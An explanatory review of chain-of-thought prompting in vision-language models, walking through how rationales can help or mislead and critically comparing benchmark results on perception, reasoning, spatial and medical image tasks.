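# Chain-of-thought prompting in vision-language models: its effect on accuracy and the reliability of small reported gains

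## What chain-of-thought prompting is and how its effect is measured

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting instructs a language model to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Researchers measure its effect against direct answering, in which the prompt asks for the answer alone. They developed the method on text, where it greatly improved scores on arithmetic word problems. Since 2023 they have tried it on vision-language models (sometimes called multimodal large language models), which take images and text as input and produce text. The benefit is less clear for these models. Reported gains are often a few percentage points, some results are losses, and the effect varies with the task, the model and the wording of the prompt.

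Before chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting had a name, Nye and colleagues had language models write down intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for tasks involving programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the method its name and first form in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples before each maths question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs also spells out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. This version, with worked examples in the prompt, is called few-shot CoT. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced zero-shot CoT in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replacing the examples with an instruction. Adding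 "Let's think step by step" after the question took one model from 10.4% to 40.7% on a benchmark of maths word problems. In both versions, the reasoning text that the model writes is called the rationale.

### How a vision-language model answers a question

Most current vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common design. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and refines the vectors so that each also carries some context from the rest of the picture. A small connecting network converts these into visual tokens, vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model takes in the visual tokens with the question and writes its reply one token at a time.

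In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, the connecting network compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch features into a single visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels therefore becomes 1024 tokens (*When to Think and When to Look*, 2025). Each token represents a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and the language model can use a small digit or a thin line in a diagram only if that detail survives the compression.

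What matters most for CoT is the writing. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on discarding superfluous visual tokens, gives the probability of a whole reply as a product over its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

P(reply | image, question) = ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | image, question, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far, so the model's own text becomes further input. The model adds only text to its input, because models of this kind generate text tokens and no visual ones, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes.

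### One question under two prompts

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact prompts used to compare direct answering with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. The direct prompt reads "Please generate the answer directly". Under the CoT prompt, the model must "FIRST think about the reasoning process as an internal monologue" and then give the final answer. Under both prompts, it must put the answer in a marked box so that a program can find it.

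One of their items is a geometry problem that asks for x, given a diagram of four angles side by side along a straight line, labeled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. Options A to E are 90, 120, 144, 156 and 168. Under the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote only the letter E, which is wrong. Under the CoT prompt, it wrote that the angles on a straight line add up to 180 degrees, set up x/6 + x/4 + x/3 + x/2 = 180, simplified this to 15x/12 = 180, found x = 144, and correctly chose C.

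On another puzzle in the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse with the CoT prompt than with the direct prompt. A hexagon consists of six triangles, five of which contain the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9, and the model has to choose the sixth number from 0, 9, 8 and 3. The right answer is 3, presumably because the numbers then form pairs that add up to ten. GPT-4o answered 3 under the direct prompt. Under the CoT prompt, it tried sums of opposite triangles, sums of three in a row and averages. It settled for a while on 6, which is not among the options, and finally answered 8 "as per some additional checks".

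Neither item is strong evidence, because Jin and colleagues chose both as illustrations and each shows a single reply from a model whose word choice was partly random. A second run might have ended differently.

There is no single standard CoT prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, told their model to "First, describe the image information relevant to the question" and then to answer. The CoT prompt in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asks the model to think step by step and "briefly describe the cues you would use" to pick an option. Asking for a description of the image differs from asking for open-ended reasoning, and there is no strong reason to expect the same effect from both.

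### What the rationale changes

Wu and colleagues write the direct condition as a conditional probability. The model draws its answer from

P(answer | image, question)

Under CoT prompting the model first draws a rationale and then an answer that depends on it:

rationale from P(rationale | image, question)

answer from P(answer | image, question, rationale)

Wei and colleagues use the term "chain of thought" only for text that leads up to an answer, and point out that explanations usually come after it. The order is essential because a rationale generated after the answer cannot change it.

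A rationale contains no information about the image that the model did not already have, as Wu and colleagues note of their descriptions, so any gain has to come from better use of that information. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model can break a problem into steps and spend more computation on problems that need more steps. Each intermediate result is then available as text for the next step. In the geometry item, the direct prompt left the model to set up and solve the equation before answering with a single letter, whereas the CoT prompt let it write down 15x/12 = 180 and continue from there. For images, Wu and colleagues add that vision-language models have had a lot of training in describing pictures, and language models in reasoning over text, so asking for a description first turns one unfamiliar task into two familiar ones. This is a plausibility argument, and it would apply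 less well to pictures that are hard to put into words.

The same dependence can do harm, because a model that misreads the image early on writes the misreading down and then builds on it. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two magnets. The model wrote in its rationale that the two south poles were facing each other, and reasoned correctly from there that like poles repel, so the magnets would push apart. In the picture a north pole faces a south pole, so they attract. The researchers had trained this small model on text alone, so it had no picture to check. A model that does receive the image can fail in the same way. On a counting item from Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven objects one by one and answered 7, but the correct count was 9.

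A little arithmetic shows how the two tendencies combine. Call a rationale sound if it reads the picture correctly. Then

P(correct) = P(sound) × P(correct | sound) + P(unsound) × P(correct | unsound)

In an invented example, a model gets 70% of items right when it answers directly. With CoT, it is right 90% of the time after a sound rationale and 20% of the time after an unsound one. If 80% of its rationales are sound, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%, which is better than answering directly. If only 60% are sound, accuracy falls to 62%, which is worse than answering directly, even though the model reasons as well as before. The comparison is rough, since pictures that are harder to read would lower the direct score too. It also leaves open how often a sound rationale leads to a right answer. Wu and colleagues saw cases in which a correct description still led to a wrong one.

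### Prompting a model and training it to reason

CoT prompting changes the input without changing the model. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long rationales without being asked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn a reward more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a reasoning model for text. For the first version, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the reply followed the required format, not on the content of the reasoning. The rationales still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training.

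Some vision-language models now also produce a chain of thought without being prompted for one. The Qwen team releases Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and non-thinking variants, and trains the thinking ones on examples with long rationales before reinforcement learning. When a user runs a thinking variant, the software inserts a marker that opens a reasoning passage, so a rationale appears every time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, likewise describes models that produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI advises users against the phrase "think step by step" with its o-series reasoning models because the chain of thought is already built in.

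Reasoning models make the effect harder to measure. Researchers can test an ordinary model with and without a rationale by changing only the prompt. They usually test a reasoning model by comparing it with its ordinary counterpart, which has different weights, so the difference in scores includes everything else that the extra training changed. The small model in the magnet example is a hybrid case because Zhang and colleagues trained it to write rationales rather than only prompting it. Their results are therefore more useful for understanding how rationales can mislead than for estimating how a prompt affects a large model.

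### Accuracy, percentage points and kinds of task

Accuracy is the share of items, meaning benchmark questions with their images, that a model answers correctly. The effect of CoT is the accuracy under the CoT prompt minus the accuracy under the direct prompt, on the same items. In that subtraction, the geometry problem counts as plus one and the hexagon as minus one, so they cancel. Items that the model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, contribute zero, so the statistics of small gains depend on the discordant items, which the model gets right under exactly one prompt.

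To score a reply, a program has to find the answer in the text, and the rules for doing so can change the score even when the reasoning stays the same. Kojima and colleagues took the first part of the reply that fitted the expected format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. The prompts in *The Cost of Reasoning* state that any deviation from the required format is incorrect. The wording used to elicit the final answer can also affect the score. Kojima and colleagues tried two phrases on StrategyQA, a text benchmark of commonsense questions. Direct answering scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the other, while CoT scored 54.8% and 52.3%. CoT therefore gained 42 points or lost 2, depending on the phrase.

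Those differences are in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points, or a relative gain of 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. Papers on CoT mix the two. Wu and colleagues report a 50% improvement on Winoground, a benchmark of 400 pairs of images whose captions contain the same words in a different order. Their score, which counts a pair only if the model matches every caption and image in it correctly, rose from 39.25% to 58.75%. That is 19.5 points, or 78 more pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe a fall from 81.63% to 69.32% as a decrease of 12.31%, but that is the decrease in points, and the relative decrease is 15%. Jin and colleagues also write a per cent sign where they mean points. They used 200 items for eight of their twelve tasks, so a gain of three points on one of those tasks is six more correct answers, which chance alone can easily produce.

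Jin and colleagues divide their twelve tasks equally into perception and reasoning, two groups that recur throughout this literature. A perception task depends mainly on what the model sees, such as counting objects, locating them or reading text in a photograph. A reasoning task needs several steps of inference after the model has read the image, as the geometry problem does. A reader might sort some of the tasks differently. One spatial reasoning item asks how many objects on a map lie to the northwest of a certain shop, which is largely a matter of locating and counting. One perception item shows a tennis scene and asks for a famous man associated with the sport, but the picture shows only the sport and does not identify the man. An average gain for either group therefore depends in part on how the researchers sorted the tasks.

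## Comparisons across many perception and reasoning tasks

Researchers first compared the effect of CoT across tasks in text-only models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, CoT raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the remaining categories, average accuracy was 56.1% without CoT and 56.8% with it.

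Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and again the large gains came on mathematical and symbolic tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. To find out why, they had models write a formal plan for a problem, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it step by step, or an external program executed it. Answering straight from the plan accounted for little of the gain on many datasets. Working through the plan accounted for much more, and the external program did better still in most settings. So in text, CoT mainly helps a model carry out calculations and keep track of intermediate results.

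If the same holds for images, CoT should help when the model still has to calculate or reason after reading the picture, and should do little when reading the picture is the whole task. Sprague and colleagues did not test this because their survey excluded multimodal models. Later work on text suggests that the benefit is shrinking as models improve. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that CoT gave non-reasoning models modest average gains but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer.

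### Twelve tasks with images

Jin and colleagues report the closest equivalent for images in a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested 14 ordinary models under both prompts on 3,400 items, with 150 to 250 drawn from each of 17 benchmarks. The models range from Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Each model answered each item once per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words.

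| Task | Group | Benchmarks (items) | Average change with CoT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | Perception | MME (200), MMStar (200), MMT-Bench (200) | no average stated |
| Reading text | Perception | TextVQA (200), OCRBench (200) | no average stated |
| Grounding (locating a described object) | Perception | RefCOCO (150), RefCOCOg (150) | −4.6 |
| Hallucination | Perception | HallusionBench (250), POPE (250) | no average stated |
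| Knowledge questions | Perception | A-OKVQA (200) | −3.3 |
| Counting | Perception | Super-CLEVR (200) | −4.8 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | MathVerse (200) | +6.1 |
| Science | Reasoning | MMMU (200) | +2.9 |
| Logic | Reasoning | PuzzleVQA (200) | depends on model size |
| Algorithms | Reasoning | AlgoPuzzleVQA (200) | depends on model size |
| Spatial reasoning | Reasoning | SpatialEval (200) | no average stated |
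| Several images | Reasoning | MUIRBench (200) | +4.9 |

Jin and colleagues plot results for all twelve tasks but state averages for only six. On logic and algorithms, CoT tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. They don't list text reading, hallucination or spatial reasoning among the tasks that gain or lose, so the changes there were probably small or varied in direction between models. The six stated averages are presumably for the tasks that stood out, and they may exaggerate how much CoT matters on a typical task.

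The gains are consistent with the text results. Jin and colleagues argue that their mathematics and science items mostly require reasoning in text once the model has a basic understanding of the picture. The gain in mathematics is about half the average that Sprague and colleagues found, but the models, benchmarks and prompts all differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of images.

For questions about several images, Jin and colleagues observed that models describe each image in turn and then reason over the descriptions. In their example, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, a reasoning model, was given a geological map and asked which of three others depicts overlapping regions in the same way. When asked to answer directly, it replied that none did. With CoT, it went through the maps one at a time, noted that one closely resembled the first, and correctly chose it.

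Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 7 instead of 9 on the counting item because it left at least two objects out of its list. It correctly counted the entries it had written, which were a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter, a gray car with a red stripe, a teal car, a small teal car and a small blue car. Writing the list did not help the model find the missing objects, because nothing in the text showed that they were missing. Five of the seven entries are cars that differ only in color, size or a stripe, so the model had to tell similar objects apart before it could name them. Unlike the geometry problem, this item required no calculation beyond counting.

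One hallucination item in the perception group is different. It shows the checker-shadow illusion, in which two tiles of the same gray appear to differ, and asks whether their colors are the same. GPT-4.1 wrote that one tile looks much darker, then identified the image as a well-known illusion and correctly answered that the colors match. The rationale helped by adding knowledge of the illusion, which overrode the apparent difference in the picture.

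Jin and colleagues suggest that perception scores fell because CoT adds unnecessary or even distracting steps. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the prompts differ in more than whether they ask for reasoning. In the grounding task, the model has to return the coordinates of a box around something like a "pink shirt". Both prompts ask for coordinates in a fixed data format and also for an option letter, although there are no options. A model that has just written a paragraph of reasoning may well be more likely to muddle these instructions, which could explain some of the 4.6-point drop. The CoT prompts also vary from task to task, with four of the twelve including "Let's think step by step", so differences in results between tasks may partly come from differences in the prompts.

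### Pictures that a caption cannot replace

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a benchmark of 1,505 questions that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built to test reasoning that depends on the picture itself. Its ten categories include spotting differences between two pictures, judging positions on game boards and solving Sudoku. The researchers also tested one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, with written captions in place of the images. Its score dropped by less than 6.35% on three established benchmarks, including MMMU, the source of the science items in the study by Jin and colleagues. On VisReason, it dropped by 48.12%. This must be a relative drop, because the thinking variant of that model scores only 22.1% on VisReason with the images. These results suggest that captions can convey most of what a model needs from the pictures in benchmarks like MMMU,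 so written rationales should work best on such benchmarks.

On VisReason, CoT raised GPT-4o's average accuracy by 1.1 points. It mainly helped with inductive and deductive reasoning and with "cue insight" (combining clues from the text and the picture). It helped little or lowered accuracy on spotting differences, three-dimensional spatial reasoning and pattern counting, where the model counts every instance of a pattern in a crowded scene. The counting result matches that of Jin and colleagues, who used different questions.

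The 1.1 points are weak evidence. VisReason's overall score gives its ten categories equal weight, however many questions each has. Nearly all the scores for pattern counting are multiples of 1/46, so that category seems to have just 46 questions. If the CoT comparison uses the same average, five more correct answers in pattern counting would be enough to raise the overall score by 1.1 points. GPT-4o also scores too low to lose much, whatever CoT does to its perception. With CoT, it scores 15.6% overall, against 71.4% for people, and 0.8% on spotting differences. VisReason gives this comparison only for GPT-4o, which is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

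Two smaller comparisons from 2026 also found losses on tasks that depend on visual perception. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that CoT lowered the accuracy of both models tested on ChartQA, which asks for values from charts, CLEVR, which asks about shapes in synthetic scenes, and CV-Bench, a vision-centered test. On ChartQA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 83.44% to 79.23%, and a 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 fell from 86.25% to 82.33%. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports clear drops for Qwen2.5-VL on benchmarks of images, 3D scenes and video, with a larger drop for the 3-billion-parameter version than for the 7-billion one. Both papers use the losses to motivate a training method they propose, which gave their authors a reason to include such results. *Learning to Group and Order*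 does add that CoT may still be effective in general.

The same division appears when researchers compare thinking and non-thinking variants of a model instead of two prompts. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about streaming video, includes nine such pairs. The thinking variant did better in eight of them on questions that require combining several frames, with an average gain of 3.9 points. On questions about the current view alone, it did worse in six, with an average loss of 1.0 point. Differences in training may account for part of these differences in score.

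### Repaired and broken answers

An average change in accuracy can combine many gains and losses on individual questions. *VidNum* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tracked these item by item on 1,167 multiple-choice questions about quantities in videos, such as how many objects appear or how often an action occurs. Each of 25 models received 48 frames per video and answered under two prompts, one asking for the option letter alone and the other asking for observations, counts or calculations before the letter. Ten models scored higher with CoT and fifteen scored lower, with changes ranging from a gain of 3.95 points for InternVL3-14B to a loss of 21.94 points for InternVL3.5-4B. The best model, GPT-5.5, rose only from 59.55% to 59.81%, while people scored 98.2%.

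For each model, Cui and colleagues then sorted the questions whose answers changed with CoT into those that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. They found both, in proportions that varied by model and question type. The project's web page, VidNum's *Zero-shot CoT*, reports that every tested model had a sizable set of correct answers that became wrong with CoT.

The same page describes CoT as helpful on questions about events and on those that combine several quantities. For open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the newer paper reports an average loss of 1.2 points on event questions and a gain of only 0.1 on combined quantities. The models or the questions may have changed between versions, but the conclusion about a whole category did not hold after an update by the same team.

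Most of the accuracy lost with CoT in *VidNum* seems to come from replies that the scoring program could not read, which Cui and colleagues count as wrong. Under this rule, CoT lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points across the 22 open-weight models. On questions where the replies with and without CoT were both readable, the average change was +0.1 points on plain counting, +0.1 on combined quantities and −1.8 on questions that first require the model to work out which things to count. InternVL3.5-4B scored 15.85% with CoT, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of its replies contained no readable answer. The full loss matters to someone choosing a prompt for such a model, but it is poor evidence that reasoning makes a model misjudge what is in a video. *OVO-S-Bench* found a similar failure, in which the thinking version of Qwen3.5 used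 up its allowance of 32,000 tokens without giving an answer letter.

The detailed results in *VidNum* also show how little one cell of such a table can establish. The scores imply that the benchmark has 120 questions about counting objects that meet some condition. With CoT, InternVL3-14B rose from 30.00% to 41.67% on these questions, which is 14 more correct answers, while the larger InternVL3-78B fell from 49.17% to 37.50%, which is 14 fewer. Either result alone would suggest that CoT has a strong effect on this kind of counting, but the two point in opposite directions. On plain object counting, InternVL3-78B gained 7 points.

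### Gains on perception tasks

Some perception results improve with CoT. In *VidNum*, scores on questions about objects rose 0.8 points on average across the open-weight models, while scores on questions about actions fell 2.5. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. It tested whether vision-language models could recognize operational design domains, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive, in driving scenes. Recall was 0.40 with the basic prompt, meaning that the model reported 40% of what it should have found. Assigning the model a role raised recall to 0.59, and adding detailed CoT instructions to the roles raised it to 0.73.

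This is probably the best recent evidence that CoT can help with perception, but it differs from the comparisons above in ways that favor a gain. Recall does not penalize false alarms, so a model can raise it by reporting more conditions. Instructions that go through the possible conditions one by one might raise recall this way even if the model sees no better. The combination was also the best of eight strategies, three of which made recognition worse, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. A checklist may still be a real advantage when the task is to notice everything in a scene, because a model answering directly has no reminder of what to look for. The model in the counting example from Jin and colleagues had no such reminder either, since it wrote its own list.

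*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) concludes that CoT prompting does worse than direct answering because vision-language models such as the open model LLaVA often write incorrect rationales. In one of its own comparisons, however, CoT scored higher, at 27.02% versus 21.62% for direct answering.

### When the direct answer also contains reasoning

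All these comparisons assume that a model asked for a direct answer gives one. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on text. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" reply. When the researchers asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer without any working, 43% of the replies on two mathematics benchmarks were still longer than 16 tokens. In a sample of these longer replies, about two thirds contained a real reasoning step. Even when the models were told not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were longer than 16 tokens.

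To get a true direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. They called this the forced baseline and compared it with the requested baseline, where the prompt only asks for the answer alone. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from CoT over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. The gains differed because the long requested answers were already a form of CoT. On questions where the open-weight models gave such long answers, they got 38.0% right with those answers, 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with CoT. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more from CoT.

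Jin and colleagues used a requested baseline, as did Cui and colleagues. If some of their models reasoned anyway, the two conditions were more alike than intended, and the measured effects of CoT, gains and losses alike, are too small. The distortion is probably larger for mathematics than for counting or grounding, because Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote long replies more often on harder questions, and counting objects or giving coordinates leaves a model less to work out in writing. The 6.1 points for mathematics may therefore be an underestimate, and the gap between reasoning and perception tasks may be wider than the table shows. Nobody seems to have repeated the forced-baseline experiment with images. The request worked in at least one case, the geometry problem from Jin and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B replied with a single letter.

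## Comparisons on spatial questions and medical images

Jin and colleagues' broad comparison uses between 150 and 600 questions per task, a small sample for judging average changes of three or four points. In 2026, two teams each studied one field in more depth. One tested spatial questions, which ask where things are, which way they face or how far away they are, and the other tested medical images. Both found that CoT lowers accuracy. These losses are in line with those on other perception tasks, since both fields depend heavily on reading the picture correctly. However, some other 2026 studies found gains or no change on similar material.

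### Thirteen spatial benchmarks

*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses thirteen multiple-choice benchmarks. Seven mostly cover single images and relations within the plane of the picture. The other six cover depth, orientation, movement or several views of one scene. The smallest has 150 questions and the largest, 3DSRBench, has about 5,200. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the number of models as sixteen, but the preprint lists seventeen by name, so seventeen is the safer figure. Eight of these are ordinary models and nine are reasoning models.

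Both prompts describe the model as "a spatial-reasoning assistant" and tell it to solve the user's question. The CoT prompt also tells it to "First output the thinking process" between one pair of tags and then the final answer between another. With either prompt, the question ends with a request to select the correct option by letter and text. The prompt without CoT does not forbid reasoning, so it is a looser baseline than Jin and colleagues' instruction, "Please generate the answer directly."

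Kancheti and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds, but the seeds hardly matter because the models answered with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the spread between runs is at most 0.8 points on any benchmark. That spread mostly reflects small numerical differences in the software and is a poor guide to how the model would do on a different set of questions.

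A second language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored each reply using the list of options. It returned the letter of the option that the reply had chosen, or a zero if there was no clear choice. This makes the scores less sensitive to formatting than those in *VidNum*, where a strict program had to find the answer. But a reply that never reaches a choice still counts as wrong. To check the scoring, Kancheti and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore one reasoning model's replies, and the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly.

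Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.68% without CoT and 59.68% with it. With CoT, it lost accuracy on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks, with drops ranging from 1.1 points on SpatialBench to 7.7 on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench (from 83.78% to 76.09%). It gained 1.7 points on 3DSRBench and 0.6 on MMSI-Bench, whose questions involve several images at once.

The average loss of 3 points weights every benchmark equally, so the 191 questions of V\*Bench count as much as the 5,200 of 3DSRBench. Weighting every question equally instead reduces the loss to a little under 2 points, because 3DSRBench has about a third of all the questions and is one of the two benchmarks on which scores improved.

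Scores on CV-Bench 3D and 3DSRBench moved in opposite directions, although both benchmarks concern three-dimensional scenes. This might be because CV-Bench 3D asks about depth, which a model may be able to judge without step-by-step reasoning, while 3DSRBench also asks about orientation, which can require inferring how a scene looks from an object's position. The explanation is limited, though, because the same model lost 4.3 points on MindCube and 4.8 on OmniSpatial, which also involve changes of viewpoint.

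The table shows the results for all eight ordinary models, with the change on three of the benchmarks.

| Model | Average without CoT (%) | Average with CoT (%) | Change in points | CV-Bench 3D | BLINK | 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52 | 55.95 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68 | 59.68 | −3.0 | −7.7 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11 | 64.50 | −2.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
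| InternVL3-8B | 42.81 | 42.23 | −0.6 | −6.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39 | 61.91 | −4.5 | +2.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33 | 37.18 | −1.2 | −6.8 | +8.8 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35 | 62.26 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05 | 65.56 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −3.6 | +1.4 |

Seven of the eight averages fell. Kancheti and colleagues describe the average loss as 3%, but the eight changes in the table average 2.1 points. The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for how much, because three quite different families of open models all lost accuracy. The losses were most consistent on BLINK, a set of questions about depth, counting, location and relations, where every model except LLaVA-1.6-7B lost 1.2 to 4.6 points.

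Random guessing would score 38.8% on average across the thirteen benchmarks. LLaVA-1.6-7B and InternVL3-8B score close to that under both prompts, so they had little spatial ability for CoT to damage, and the changes in their average scores are hard to interpret.

InternVL3.5-38B has the largest average loss in the table, and more than half of it comes from two benchmarks. With CoT, its score fell from 30.6% to 12.7% on MMSI-Bench and from 47.1% to 31.4% on MindCube. Without these two benchmarks, its average loss is 2.2 points instead of 4.5. The other seven models all score between 23.6% and 34.1% on MMSI-Bench with CoT, so the 12.7% seems to come less from poor spatial judgment than from replies in which the judge could find no answer choice. *VidNum* (Cui et al.) reports something similar with a smaller InternVL3.5 model.

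After these corrections, a reasonable estimate is that chain-of-thought prompting lowers the accuracy of open models from 2024 and 2025 by about 2 points on spatial questions. The loss is fairly consistent across models but varies much more across benchmarks, so the estimate would poorly predict the effect on any single kind of spatial question.

### Five medical benchmarks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, ran the same kind of comparison on medical images, including radiology scans and pathology slides. Their direct prompt was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Their CoT prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. They allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens and averaged results over three runs. Two of the seven models, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, are designed for medicine.

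| Model | Direct, average (%) | CoT, average (%) | Change in points | Largest loss on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.3 | −5.8 (SLAKE) |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17 | 58.19 | −5.0 | −12.5 (VQA-RAD) |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.5 | −18.7 (OmniMedVQA) |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.3 | −24.1 (SLAKE) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.1 | −14.2 (PMC-VQA) |
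| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.3 | −7.3 (OmniMedVQA) |
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.4 | −2.4 (VQA-RAD) |

Every model did worse on average with CoT. Accuracy fell in 34 of the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, and the exception, InternVL3-8B on Path-VQA, gained less than a tenth of a point. This is the most uniform negative result in the literature on CoT with images, and the losses are larger than those on spatial questions.

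Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a medical perception bottleneck. Medical images contain subtle, specialized signs that a model may misdescribe at the start of its rationale, and the error then carries through to the answer. They tested this by altering the images and supplying expert descriptions, which restored some of the lost accuracy.

The pattern of losses in the table suggests that the difficulty of the images is not the only cause. If it were, most of the models should struggle on the same benchmarks. But the largest loss falls on SLAKE for two models, VQA-RAD for two, OmniMedVQA for two and PMC-VQA for one. Gemini-3-Flash lost 14.2 points on PMC-VQA but an average of only 2.8 on the other four benchmarks. Hulu-Med lost about 24 points on SLAKE and 23 on Path-VQA, but under 5 on OmniMedVQA. Losses this large and uneven could arise when a particular model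 responds badly to a particular combination of prompt and question format.

The scoring may also contribute. The five benchmarks mix multiple-choice, closed and open-ended questions. The direct prompt requires a word or phrase, the usual form of reference answers to open questions. The CoT prompt does not limit the length of the boxed answer, so a model could give the right finding in a full sentence and fail a strict match. Wu, Yang and colleagues followed the Hulu-Med developers' evaluation setting but do not describe how they matched replies to reference answers, so it is hard to judge how much this matters.

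The two medical models had the largest losses, 8.5 and 14.3 points, against an average of 3.8 for the other five. Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest that direct answers from such models may rely more on associations in medical language. A model that has learned which short answer usually goes with which question can score well without using the image much, and asking it to reason step by step may move it away from the kind of reply it learned to give. On that reading, part of Hulu-Med's 14-point loss reflects how specialized its direct answers are. The general models' losses, between 1.4 and 5.1 points, are better evidence of the effect of CoT itself.

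### Opposite results on CV-Bench and BLINK

Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL on five general benchmarks, and CoT raised accuracy on all five. Gains are unsurprising on three of them, ScienceQA, AI2D and MathVista, which test science, diagrams and mathematics. The other two are CV-Bench and BLINK. On these, Kancheti and colleagues found that CoT lowered accuracy for all three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, except that the smallest gained 0.6 points on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench. Wu, Yang and colleagues present their gains only in a chart, so readers can compare the directions of the effects but not their exact sizes.

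| | Kancheti and colleagues | Wu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model | Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters | Qwen3-VL-Instruct |
| Prompt without CoT | Leaves the form of the reply open | Demands a single word or phrase |
| Prompt with CoT | Thinking and answer in separate tags | Step by step, with the answer in a box |
| Runs | Three, with greedy decoding | Three, averaged |
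| Longest reply | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Scoring | A language model identifies the chosen option | No description |
| Effect of CoT on CV-Bench | Mostly losses | Gain |
| Effect of CoT on BLINK | Losses of 2.6 to 4.6 points | Gain |

The limit on reply length cannot explain the disagreement, because the study that found a gain from CoT had the tighter limit, which would cut off long rationales and hurt CoT.

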